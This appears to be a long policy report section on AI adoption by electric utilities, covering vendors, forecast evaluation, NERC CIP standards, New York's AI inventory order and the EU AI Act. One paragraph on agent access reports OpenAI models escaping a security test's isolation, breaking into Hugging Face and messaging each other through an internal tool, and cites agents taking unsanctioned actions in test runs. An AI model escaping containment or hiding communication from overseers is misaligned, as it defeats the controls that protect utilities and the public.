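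Santee Cooper, a public power utility in South Carolina, is at an earlier stage. In September 2026 it was still working with Google on a local version of WeatherNext 2, Google's weather model. A one-degree error changes the utility's power needs by about 100 megawatts, which can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the coldest winter day. POWER Magazine's *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (2026) reports that the utility's AI tools went from concept to production in weeks, but also that Santee Cooper has not yet tested its financial-planning tool in production.

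Before a new power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate how the grid would cope. Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, takes 18 to 27 months to study new power stations and hopes that a tool from Hitachi and NVIDIA will cut that time by up to 80%. It expected to start pilots in the winter of 2025–26 and planned to keep its conventional studies available for comparison. The French grid operator RTE has tested AI agents, programs that plan and carry out several steps themselves, on models of real-size grids. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) call for an audit trail and human approval of critical actions before RTE relies on the agents.

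The largest deployment that advises on daily operations is probably Grid Composer, which NextEra uses across its Florida utility's power stations. It compares the staff's plan for running the stations with its own. NextEra credits it with more than $20 million in savings between January and early September 2026, but POWER Magazine doesn't explain how the company calculated that figure. In 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, was piloting Genie, an assistant from the software firm OATI that searches equipment outage reports for the ones that matter. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is also paying for tools to support operators in real time.

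Closed-loop AI is the rarest kind and the hardest to identify. Stewart and colleagues' main example is Entergy Louisiana, whose system has reportedly prevented 536 outages by rerouting power automatically. But they also say it predicts which transformers will fail so that crews can replace them, which leaves the decision with people. It is unclear how much the AI does on its own. In some wildfire systems, an AI warning can trigger a power line shutdown, so a utility may be buying a control system when it thinks it is only buying a detector.

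### Who sells AI to utilities

Stewart and colleagues distinguish vendors that know utilities and are adding AI to their products from AI firms that have noticed an opportunity in utilities. Some utilities have also become vendors.

| Kind of seller | Examples | What helps it win orders |
|---|---|---|
| Established makers of grid equipment and software | GE Vernova, Siemens, Schneider Electric, Hitachi, Itron, OATI | Utilities already run its products |
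| Specialist firms | ThinkLabs, GridCARE, Pano, Uplight | It concentrates on a few problems |
| Cloud and chip companies | Google, NVIDIA | It supplies the computing that other sellers need |
| AI laboratories | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek | Its general models can do many jobs |
| Utilities | NextEra, Dairyland Power Cooperative | It has used the product itself |

Established makers emphasise what newcomers lack. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), a Siemens Energy manager argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cybersecurity, both of which Siemens Energy sells. Dairyland, a Midwestern cooperative, offers other rural cooperatives a private AI system, VoltWrite, as a safer alternative to public models.

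The groups overlap. ThinkLabs, which sells an assistant for grid planners, began inside GE. Google sells cloud computing, develops its own models, and works directly with the grid operator PJM through its Tapestry project (Google, 2026).

### One model beneath several products

A utility that buys from two vendors to spread its risk may still depend on one model. NextEra built Grid Composer on Google's Gemini platform and now sells the underlying tools to other utilities as Optos, through Google's online marketplace. A utility that buys Optos and a neighbour that buys directly from Google both rely on Google, even though they buy from different vendors.

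Utilities that use the same weather model could be affected by the same forecasting error. Google Cloud's *Charging up* reports that NextEra is deploying WeatherNext 2, which Santee Cooper has also chosen. If the model underestimated a cold spell across the Southeast, utilities in Florida and South Carolina could run short of power in the same hours and bid against each other for the same spare supply.

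Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious forecasting failure. If their models fail independently, the chance that five or more utilities fail in the same year is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten use one model and every failure comes from a flaw in it, that chance rises to 1 in 100. Each utility's own risk is 1% either way, so none of them has a reason to pay more for a different model.

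NVIDIA also supplies technology for Hitachi's study tool, Itron's planned AI meters and a chatbot that Southern California Edison uses to troubleshoot its communications network. Itron's existing platform supports more than 13 million devices. A flaw in any software they share could affect all three products, much as weaknesses in ProConOS affected a dozen brands of controller.

Products that share a model won't necessarily fail together, because each vendor adds its own data and checks. Some products also use the model only to operate conventional software. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Oak Ridge National Laboratory of an agent that works this way. The agent ran studies on a test grid with 10,000 connection points, for example by adding a large customer and then simulating a short circuit nearby. The researchers tested the agent in 30 sessions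 with each of four models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the maker of GLM. In all 120 sessions the agent gave the simulator the right commands, and the results matched a human engineer's.

In the reports the models wrote afterwards, Tsybina and colleagues could trace every number from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to a recorded result, compared with 94% of those from GLM-5.3. Most of the untraced numbers were correct. The worst mistakes came in two sessions where GLM-5.3 attributed a voltage from one part of the grid to another, so its report put the voltage drop from the new customer at under 3% of the normal level when it was about 16%. An automatic check of the numbers would have missed this, because each number was correct for some part of the grid.

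### What vendors advertise

Utilities seldom publish how they score bids for AI, so advertising is the best public clue to what vendors think will win orders. Much of it is about speed. NextEra built the first version of Grid Composer in under 12 weeks, and the American Public Power Association repeats the claim that WeatherNext 2 can generate hundreds of scenarios in under a minute. The other main theme is savings. Google Cloud says Santee Cooper aims to save up to $3 million a year, which equals the cost of 30 hours of one-degree errors at the worst winter price.

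Ease of integration matters too, because a new tool has to work with software that may be decades old. In Latitude Media's *The state of utility AI adoption*, a former innovation manager at Consumers Energy warns that a product with much richer data could overwhelm a utility's existing system. Most prices for these products are not public.

Some products save money by using up a safety margin. Martucci (2026) reports in *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity* that OATI wants federal funding for software that it says could increase the high-voltage grid's capacity by up to 20%. The package includes dynamic line rating, which calculates how much power a line can carry in the current weather. Older ratings assume a hot day with little wind, so a line can carry more than its rating on a cool, windy day. But that cautious assumption also protected against unforeseen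 errors, and a utility that uses all the extra capacity gives up that protection.

Tsybina and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their simulations. The cheapest way to run the test grid left 25 points close to a voltage limit. After a simulated short circuit, between 32 and 67 points exceeded the upper limit, though by less than 0.05% of normal voltage.

### Average error and the worst hour

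A buyer that measures the wrong thing can pick the riskier product even when both vendors are honest. Suppose a utility with 10,000 megawatts of demand and enough reserves to cover an 8% error compares two forecasts.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 2% | 2.5% |
| Largest error | 12%, in one hour per thousand | 6% |
| Average error | 2.01% | 2.5% |
| Hours a year beyond the reserve | About 9 | 0 |

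If the tender scores average error, A wins, because its worst hours add only 0.01 percentage points to the average. If A's large errors are all underestimates, the utility is 400 megawatts short for about nine hours a year. Even if these hours came at random, a 30-day trial would have a 49% chance of including none of them. In practice they probably cluster in extreme weather, so a trial in a mild April would provide almost no evidence about them.

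A could still be the cheaper choice. At Santee Cooper's worst price, which works out at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, buying the missing power would cost about $3.5 million a year. If ordinary errors cost $10 per megawatt-hour, A's better accuracy the rest of the time saves $4.4 million. But this assumes somebody has 400 megawatts to sell. If neighbouring utilities use the same forecast, they may be short too, and in that case the utility will have to cut off customers.

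The utility could avoid this by scoring the number of hours beyond its reserve, using several years of past weather that includes severe storms and cold spells. It could also ask for probabilities, which WeatherNext 2 gives for up to 15 days ahead, according to Utility Dive. The utility could then check whether events the model rates at 1% happen about 1% of the time. Events rated at one in a thousand are much harder to check because even several years of data contain few of them.

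### Models that guess

An AI adviser in a control room should indicate when it lacks the information to answer. A confident wrong answer could mislead an operator much as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003 when they failed to sound. Utility Dive reports that New York's regulators worry about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Stewart and colleagues warn that customer chatbots are often eager to please and may answer a badly phrased question wrongly.

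A buyer who scores only correct answers won't see how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 18 and admits that it doesn't know the other 12. Another answers 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on two and admits that it doesn't know the other 38. The first is more useful to a researcher who checks everything, but an operator with five minutes to act may be better off with the second, because an operator who is told "I don't know" will turn to the manual or a colleague.

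A product that looks up answers in the utility's own manuals may give fewer unsupported answers. Southern California Edison's chatbot works this way, though Stewart and colleagues still want strict checks on its answers.

Models that do a job equally well can differ widely in how far an operator can check their answers. In the Oak Ridge study, all four models ran the simulations correctly, but GLM-5.3 wrote a fully traceable report in 4 of its 30 sessions and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6, compared with all 30 for GPT-6 Luna. A model could also do well on traceability and badly at admitting ignorance, or the reverse. A utility therefore has to test the exact model inside the product for both, using the utility's own questions, and test again after a model update.

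### Competition and precaution

Critics of the AI race argue that competition makes developers less careful, because a firm that stops to test loses customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two vendors would normally split a $100 million market equally. Six more months of testing costs $5 million, and a vendor that releases early while its rival tests takes 70% of sales.

| Vendor's choice | Its earnings if the rival tests | Its earnings if the rival releases early |
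|---|---|---|
| Test | $45 million | $25 million |
| Release early | $70 million | $50 million |

Each vendor earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both skip the tests and together save $10 million. If the tests would have prevented $40 million of losses to utilities and their customers, society is $30 million worse off.

Industrial buyers may be too cautious to let this happen. If buyers with 36% of the market refuse untested products, a vendor that releases early against a rival that tests gets 70% of the remaining $64 million, or $44.8 million, slightly less than it would earn by testing. Testing also pays better if the rival releases early. But buyers' caution has this effect only if they can tell which products have been tested, which is difficult when much of a product's quality is hidden. Utilities could easily make up 36% of the customers for a grid-planning tool,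 but they are a small part of the market for a general model from OpenAI or Google. Their caution should therefore influence the firms that build utility products more than the laboratories that supply the models.

There is some evidence that energy vendors are racing to add AI to their products. Stewart and colleagues say vendors do this to show how modern they are, and warn that early adopters will suffer from the poor implementations. They also expect small utilities to adopt AI despite the risks because they fear missing out on savings, although these utilities often can't get a vendor to change its product. These claims are the judgements of experienced engineers, not measurements of how much testing vendors skipped.

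Most of the evidence of caution comes from utilities and people who work with them. An opinion article in POWER Magazine describes utilities as starting with low-risk uses and waiting for tools that meet their standards. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* reports that speakers on a panel that included Southern Company wanted inspection software to explain why it had flagged a defect before they sent out a crew. ERCOT blames its own slow adoption partly on models that are hard to interpret.

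This caution mostly affects where utilities use AI, and there is much less evidence that it affects which vendor they choose. A utility that keeps a tool out of the control room protects its customers, but it doesn't reward the vendor that tested more. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. Yet one expert in the article doubts that most utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, or explain its actions. If that is right, many have already bought products without insisting on a usable record. New York's regulator has only just ordered its utilities to list the AI they use.

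Keeping a person in charge also protects less if that person gradually loses the skill to question the software's output. Stewart and colleagues worry that people will come to rely on AI to run a grid they no longer understand. Santee Cooper has promised to keep a human in the loop and requires training for employees who use Gemini, but the training covers the technology and confidential data. Its operators will also need practice forecasting without AI to catch a bad forecast on the coldest morning of the year.

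## How existing reliability standards apply to AI

The CIP standards do not mention or forbid artificial intelligence. FERC describes them as results-based, meaning each utility decides how to comply. A language model in a control room has to meet the same requirements as any other software there. Whether those requirements apply to a particular AI tool depends on how it can affect the grid, where it runs and what it connects to.

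### When an AI tool falls under the standards

Under NERC's main test, a computer counts as part of a grid control system if its failure or misuse would affect important grid equipment within 15 minutes of when the computer is needed. Having spare equipment that would take over doesn't exempt it. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) explains that every system that meets the test gets at least a low-impact rating. Most of the detailed requirements apply only to systems rated medium impact or higher.

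A tool can also come under the rules because of its location or the information it holds. If it shares a protected network with a high- or medium-impact system, the utility must secure it even if it does nothing for the grid, because an attacker could use it to reach that system. A utility must also control who can see documents that would help an attacker, such as a plan of its control network, wherever it stores them.

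A utility might use a forecasting service that runs in a vendor's cloud. Every afternoon, the utility sends its recent demand and receives an hourly forecast for the next day. Almost none of the CIP standards apply to this service, because its failure would not affect any equipment within 15 minutes. But a forecast that is 1,000 megawatts too low could leave the utility short of power the next morning. The test depends on how quickly a tool can do harm, regardless of how much. More of the standards would apply if the utility fed the forecasts directly into the program that adjusts its generators every few seconds.

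The utility also has to be careful about uploading network plans, though past demand data is usually harmless. Until January 2024, three parts of the standards unintentionally kept protected information out of the cloud altogether, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*. A revised CIP-004 removed that obstacle. Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, advises utilities in *Grid Transformation* to reconsider their access controls when they adopt new technology, because it often brings new risks.

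An AI assistant that advises operators in a control centre, such as the eGridGPT assistant described by the US national laboratory NREL, is harder to classify. It sends no commands, so the utility can argue that an operator would catch a mistake. But FirstEnergy's alarm software sent no commands either, and its failure contributed to the 2003 blackout. The argument that an assistant's failure would do no harm within 15 minutes weakens as operators rely on it more in emergencies. If the assistant is on the control system's network, the utility has to secure it in any case.

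The utility first decides how to classify its AI adviser, and an auditor may question that decision later. A utility that calls the adviser a reference tool and keeps it on the office network avoids most of the requirements. Plant managers once had a similar reason to keep equipment off lists of critical equipment.

### Models on a vendor's computers

If an AI adviser counts as part of the control system, the utility can hardly run it on a model in the cloud. For an audit, it would have to show who can enter the vendor's data centre, who can log in to the machines and which patches they have. Energy Central explains that the team behind the current definitions considered only systems on the utility's own premises. Utilities use the cloud far more for office work than for running equipment.

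This rule favors vendors that can install a model on the utility's own servers. A laboratory that offers its best model only as an online service may lose control-room business to a vendor whose weaker model runs locally. The rule protects the control network, but the utility may get worse advice as a result.

NERC has been working on cloud rules since 2023 and has already started over once. According to *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* by WECC, which enforces the standards in the western states, the drafting team spent January to August 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards, with one new standard for whatever was left. This approach required too many changes, and the new standard would have been huge. In August the team decided to write a separate series instead, and asked the industry for comments on the idea from December 2025 to February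 2026. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* described this "100-series" as a parallel, more flexible set of rules that NERC was still exploring.

Meanwhile, utilities still have to follow the old rules. In FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), staff reported that most of the processes they audited met the requirements, but advised utilities to evaluate the compliance risk of cloud services and to check the work of outside firms that handle compliance for them, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) summarises. Neither this advice nor the cloud security profile that the Energy Department published on December 1, 2026 is binding. The profile mentions the CIP standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity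 Profile*.

### A model update that leaves no record

CIP-010 governs changes to high- and medium-impact systems. Under the version now in force, the utility must keep a baseline record of each system's operating system, installed software, open ports and security patches. Any change to that baseline needs approval.

A hypothetical adviser program, version 4.2, runs on a server that counts as part of a high-impact system and sends queries to a model that the vendor hosts. Few utilities would get this arrangement past an auditor today, but it shows the problem most clearly. The table compares an ordinary upgrade to version 4.3 with the vendor switching to a new model.

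| Step under CIP-010 | Upgrade from 4.2 to 4.3 | New model behind version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Lists version 4.2 | Lists version 4.2 and says nothing about the model |
| Approval | A manager approves the upgrade | Nobody asks for approval |
| Check of source and integrity | An engineer verifies the file before installing it | The utility installs no file |
| Test | Staff test the upgrade before using it | No test |
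| Update of the record | The baseline changes to 4.3 within 30 days | The baseline still looks correct |
| Search for unapproved changes, every 35 days | Would find a version 4.3 that nobody had approved | Finds version 4.2, as expected |

If a utility's old model advised operators to reduce the flow on a 1,000-megawatt line at 950 megawatts, and the new model does so only at 990, the operators lose 40 megawatts of safety margin, but the utility's records show no change.

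A model on the utility's own server is easier to control, because somebody has to deliver the new file. Even then, the utility could miss the change if the vendor ships the model as data and doesn't change the program's version number. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* gives two more examples of changes that may never enter a utility's approval process. A vendor may activate extra functions in software the utility approved long before, or staff may give a permitted tool access to another database.

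Even if staff ran the CIP-010 test, it would not show whether the software still gives good answers after a change. The test only requires them to confirm that security controls, such as passwords and blocked ports, still work. The water utility whose pumps would start but not stop after a patch could have passed a test like this.

### Order No. 919 and the next CIP-010

FERC's Order No. 919 of March 2026 approved a new version, CIP-010-5, as part of a package that lets utilities use virtualization. A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer, and one physical server can run many of them. NERC dropped the baseline, a fixed list of the software on each computer, because such a list makes little sense if machines can appear, move and disappear within minutes.

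Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a change needs approval if it would "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls", and the utility defines which changes qualify. NERC lists software updates as a possible example. Staff must then verify that the altered controls still work and, for high-impact systems, test them before the change goes live.

The new version of the standard suits virtual machines better, but it doesn't help with AI advice. A model update that moves the warning from 950 to 990 megawatts doesn't change any password or firewall, so it needs no approval. The new version is also weaker in one respect, because a new software version number no longer triggers the process regardless of what the software does. A utility could replace a model on its own server and decide that no security control was affected, though it would still have to verify where the file came from.

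Neither version applies to a utility with only low-impact systems. According to NERC (2026), most of the operational technology on the high-voltage grid is now in that category or below it.

The order also changed how utilities get exceptions. Until now, a utility whose equipment couldn't meet certain requirements had to apply for approval and propose another protection. FERC created that process in 2008 so that utilities wouldn't have to scrap old equipment early. The new standards instead apply those requirements "per system capability", which lets the utility decide whether its system can meet them. FERC (2026) worried that nobody would know how often utilities used this exception. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make utilities report each use and give the commission yearly totals, but it did not restore prior approval.

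NERC's example of a system that would qualify for an exception is a "black box" device with few settings, which could also describe a vendor's AI model. The requirement to check for unapproved changes every 35 days allows exceptions, so a utility might argue that it can't monitor a model whose vendor reveals nothing about changes. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on NERC's criteria. The Edison Electric Institute told FERC that utilities will need more exceptions as requirements become more advanced, while NERC expected little change in their number.

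The vendor GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud systems in the same order, but FERC ruled the subject out of scope. Utilities that want to comply before the July 2028 deadline can choose one of three dates, the first in late November 2026.

### Testing a new version and going back

A utility can ask the vendor for a fixed version of the model without waiting for a standard, so that the product doesn't switch to a newer version automatically. It should also ask about the instructions and filters around the model, because the vendor can change those without changing the model's name.

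When a new version arrives, the utility can run its own regression test, which puts the same questions to both versions and looks for answers that got worse. For a system that advises operators, the questions could be 400 past situations in which experienced operators agree on the right action. Even if the new version gets 390 right and the old one 388, the new one may have corrected 11 old mistakes and introduced nine new ones. Operators who had learned where the old version was unreliable would not know about the nine, so engineers should examine each of them before approving the change. They should also run each question several times, since a model's answers may vary.

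A 400-question test can easily miss rare faults. If the new version fails in one situation in a thousand, there is a 67% chance that no question will expose the fault. The utility would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and few control rooms have that many well-documented emergencies. The utility could generate more test cases with a simulator, or run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks and compare their advice before operators see it.

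All of this takes time, so the utility needs advance notice. It also needs to be able to return to the old version if the new one performs poorly, which is possible only while the old one is still available. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a preview, not a permanent product. It announced in April that it would withdraw the model from its developer interface, and did so in July. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later, in January 2026, after about six months' notice. A control system that runs for 15 years would outlast eight successive models with that lifespan.

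The intervals in the standards look long compared with the time some AI models stay available. CIP-010 requires a vulnerability assessment every 15 months, so GPT-4.5 could have been released and retired between two assessments. The draft of CIP-013-4 would let a utility install a product in a high-impact system based on an assessment up to 24 months old, which is longer than Claude 3 Opus was available.

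A utility can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and keep. Virtualization makes this more practical because staff can keep the old and new versions in separate virtual machines on one server and switch back in minutes. However, the utility, rather than the vendor, then has to find the model's flaws, and after a few years it may be relying on a model far weaker than anything on sale. For a hosted model, the only lasting fallback is a procedure that works without AI, which operators have to practise.

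### Access for AI agents

CIP-004 governs who may use grid control systems. Before giving people access, the utility must train them, check seven years of their criminal history and approve the access they need for their job. It must also check the list of approved people every quarter and, when it dismisses someone, finish removing that person's access within 24 hours. These requirements do not fit an AI agent, which has no criminal history and is not employed.

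An agent will most likely work through an employee's account. An engineer allowed to read outage plans and change relay settings might ask an agent to summarise the plans. If the agent logs in as the engineer, it can change the settings too, and the log will show the engineer's name. A separate account that can only read outage plans would prevent this. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises on the CIP standards, also asks whether utilities record an agent's instructions and actions well enough to reconstruct an incident.

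Two incidents from 2026 show why the permissions matter, although neither involved a utility. In July, OpenAI's models got around the isolation of a security test, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and sent each other messages through an internal tool meant for installing software. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. These were tests of hacking ability, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how an assistant that reads outage plans would behave. But if a utility leaves one approved connection open for updates, an agent might use it for something else.

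Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that FERC staff's 2026 audit lessons covered AI tools' access under CIP-004, new generators that ran before their owners had registered them, and vendors that controlled several plants at once. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes a common pattern in which equipment or software could do more than the utility's last review had assessed. The lessons don't show how many utilities had the problem.

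Ampyx Cyber asks which updates to an AI agent should reopen its access approval. A new connection or permission clearly should. The need is less obvious when a more capable model keeps the same permissions, but a manager who approved an agent that struggled to follow a menu has not really approved one that can write its own programs.

### Whether AI needs its own standard

NERC has so far issued only advice on AI. Its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations covers human oversight and validation, but an auditor can't penalise a utility for ignoring it. NERC's CIP roadmap of January 2026 examines where the standards have fallen behind, and lists attacks on AI tools as a risk. In its example, poisoned training data makes voltage controls swing back and forth until customers lose power. None of the roadmap's recommendations concerns AI, but it does recommend that NERC give the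 cloud project high priority, and it lists AI among the areas where grid companies are adopting the cloud.

That partly reflects what the industry thought. Slides from Texas RE (2026) show that companies surveyed for the roadmap ranked attacks on AI tools 18th of 34 risks and cloud break-ins eighth. They answered in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face incident. The survey also covered only security risks, so it didn't measure how worried they were about an AI giving bad advice with no attacker involved.

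There is a reasonable case for leaving the standards unchanged. Utilities already have to keep the grid stable whatever software they use. NERC's TOP-001 standard requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and TOP-010 requires a warning when the alarm software fails, a warning FirstEnergy's operators lacked. A conventional study every half hour will catch some bad AI advice before it does much damage. A standard for AI would also become outdated quickly. If NERC had written one in July 2024, when it submitted CIP-010-5, and the two standards had moved at the same speed, utilities would be preparing to comply in 2028 with rules written for 2024 chatbots.

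Even with these duties, a utility can meet every CIP-010 requirement on changes and never find out that its AI adviser has become less cautious. The half-hourly study is a weaker safeguard if the same AI helps prepare it, or if the harm takes only ten minutes and can happen between studies.

A narrow amendment looks better than a new standard. NERC could extend the approval and testing rules to any change that alters the advice or commands operators rely on. The amendment wouldn't need to mention AI, and it would also cover a new formula in a conventional forecasting program. However, utilities might keep outdated models to avoid repeated tests, or move useful tools out of the control room so that the rule didn't apply. Like everything under section 215, the amendment would also bind only the utility, which can't test a change its vendor hasn't disclosed.

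## New rules for AI and whom they bind

Several governments have begun to write rules for AI, separate from the reliability standards. New York has ordered its utilities to report what AI they use. The EU's AI Act places duties on both the vendor and the utility, and bills in the US Congress would place duties on the companies that develop the models. The official advice on AI in control systems is not binding.

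### New York's inventory

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI, along with their AI policies, within 60 days (by about November 16). After that they must report twice a year, and they must state whether each use relies on classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

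The order's definition, which Utility Dive quotes, covers any machine-based system that works towards objectives people have defined and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Congress used almost the same words in a 2020 law. Taken literally, this wording covers both a chatbot and a statistical demand forecast that a utility has run since the 1990s.

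This will produce long lists, but it stops a utility from deciding that a tool isn't important enough to mention. The first version of CIP-002 allowed utilities that kind of choice. New York's order also covers gas, water and local power distribution, which section 215 does not.

Two reports a year can still miss models that are introduced and replaced between reports. If a vendor replaces the model behind a product in December and again in March, a utility that reports in November and May would never list the December model. Press accounts of the order also don't mention a duty to name the vendor or the underlying model. Those names could show, for example, that six utilities get their forecasts from the same weather model, which no single utility could find out from its own records.

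The commission plans to judge the utilities' policies for "adequacy and robustness against commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". The best-known frameworks are voluntary, but a utility that ignores them may now have to explain its decision to the commission, which sets its prices. A good policy is still weak evidence of good practice, as the auditors of the smart-grid grants found.

National Grid promised to provide its inventory, but it isn't yet clear what the utilities filed in November or how strictly the commission will judge those filings.

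Other state commissions have done less. Arizona opened an inquiry in March 2026 that covers electricity, gas and the larger water companies. Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026) asks these utilities how they use AI in forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and promises a workshop before the end of the year. The announcement emphasises AI's potential benefits for customers, while New York's order emphasises the risk of depending on it. Minnesota's commission has so far dealt mainly with the use of AI in documents submitted to it. The State of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* asks people to disclose AI-generated material in their submissions.

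EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* predicts that commissions will ask what an AI system does, how the utility logs it and who is accountable when it fails. A utility can answer the last question itself, but it often needs information from its vendor to answer the other two, and a state commission can't order the vendor to cooperate.

### The EU AI Act in a gas network

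The EU's AI Act directly binds any vendor that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the vendor is based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American vendor therefore has to comply with the Act when it sells in Rotterdam, but not when it sells in Ohio.

The Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains the two ways a system can qualify. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, that list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

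Suppose a vendor sells a Dutch gas company an AI system that monitors a pipeline and warns the control room before the pressure gets too high. The system protects the pipe and the people nearby, so it is probably a safety component. A system that forecasts the next day's demand probably isn't one, even though a bad forecast could leave a city short of gas.

Closed-loop AI is harder to classify. The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI that opens and closes valves in normal operation might not fit that description, although it could do more harm than the warning system. The Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a court might well decide that the valve controller counts as a safety component.

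The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding and leave the final word to the EU's Court of Justice. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft, a system can be high-risk even if a human is involved, because only its intended purpose counts. The vendor of the pressure monitor therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that an operator reads the warnings. An American utility, by contrast, can use much the same argument to keep an AI adviser outside the CIP standards.

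However, the vendor states the intended purpose, and it could sell the monitor as a reference tool that customers should not rely on for safety. If the gas company relied on it for safety anyway, the company would have changed the purpose and would take on the vendor's duties under the Act. A vendor can also argue that a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because the AI only converts pressure readings into a standard format, but it must document that assessment.

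The Act calls the firm that puts a system on the market the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

| | Provider (usually the vendor) | Deployer (usually the utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and testing | Manages known risks, checks the training data, and tests accuracy and security | Makes sure the data it feeds in are suitable |
| Instructions | Writes them, including the system's known limits | Follows them |
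| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand and stop it | Assigns trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Faults | Monitors the system in use and corrects it | Stops using it if it becomes dangerous, and tells the provider |
| Serious incidents | Reports them to the authorities | Informs the provider immediately, then the authorities |

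These duties would give a European utility some things that an American one must negotiate, such as a deadline for incident reports. The AI Act gives the provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But most power cuts end within hours, so they may not count as irreversible. The provider might not have to report a six-hour blackout under this rule if nobody was hurt and little was damaged.

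### Who checks the vendor

The vendor does its own conformity assessment for the pipeline monitor, without an outside laboratory. It checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the product as documented. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

EU law is stricter for some much smaller systems. It could require an outside check of the AI that controls the flame in a household gas boiler, but not of the AI that protects a pipeline supplying 100,000 boilers. The boiler AI may need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

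The vendor must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the new model behind the monitor warned at a pressure 4% higher than before, the vendor would have to consider whether the product still met the Act's requirements. This is an improvement on CIP-010, which may not require anyone to consider the effect of such a change. But the vendor itself decides whether a modification is substantial, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

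If the monitor runs on a general model from another company, the vendor is responsible for a component it can't fully inspect. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give information to firms that build on them. For high-risk systems, the vendor and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical help the vendor needs. A small specialist firm may struggle to get much information or help from a large AI laboratory, but it can at least cite a legal duty.

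Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million, far more than it would normally risk under a software contract with a liability cap. Deployers face the same maximum. The fines apply only to breaches of the Act, so a vendor that followed the rules would not owe one even if its system caused an explosion.

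### Sixteen more months

The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, enacted. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the Annex III list, such as the pipeline monitor, now have until December 2, 2027. AI in regulated products, such as the boiler, has until August 2, 2028.

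Part of the reason was that vendors had no agreed way to show compliance. The authorities presume that a vendor meets a legal requirement if it follows the matching harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the EU has officially recognised. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that they have published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and are still working on the rest. Vendors can therefore get official guidance on how to organise their companies, but not yet on how to test their products.

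Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are mostly cosmetic because they delay the rules without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems. A utility might worry more about the products it buys before the infrastructure rules apply, since a vendor that updates its model every three months can release five more versions by then.

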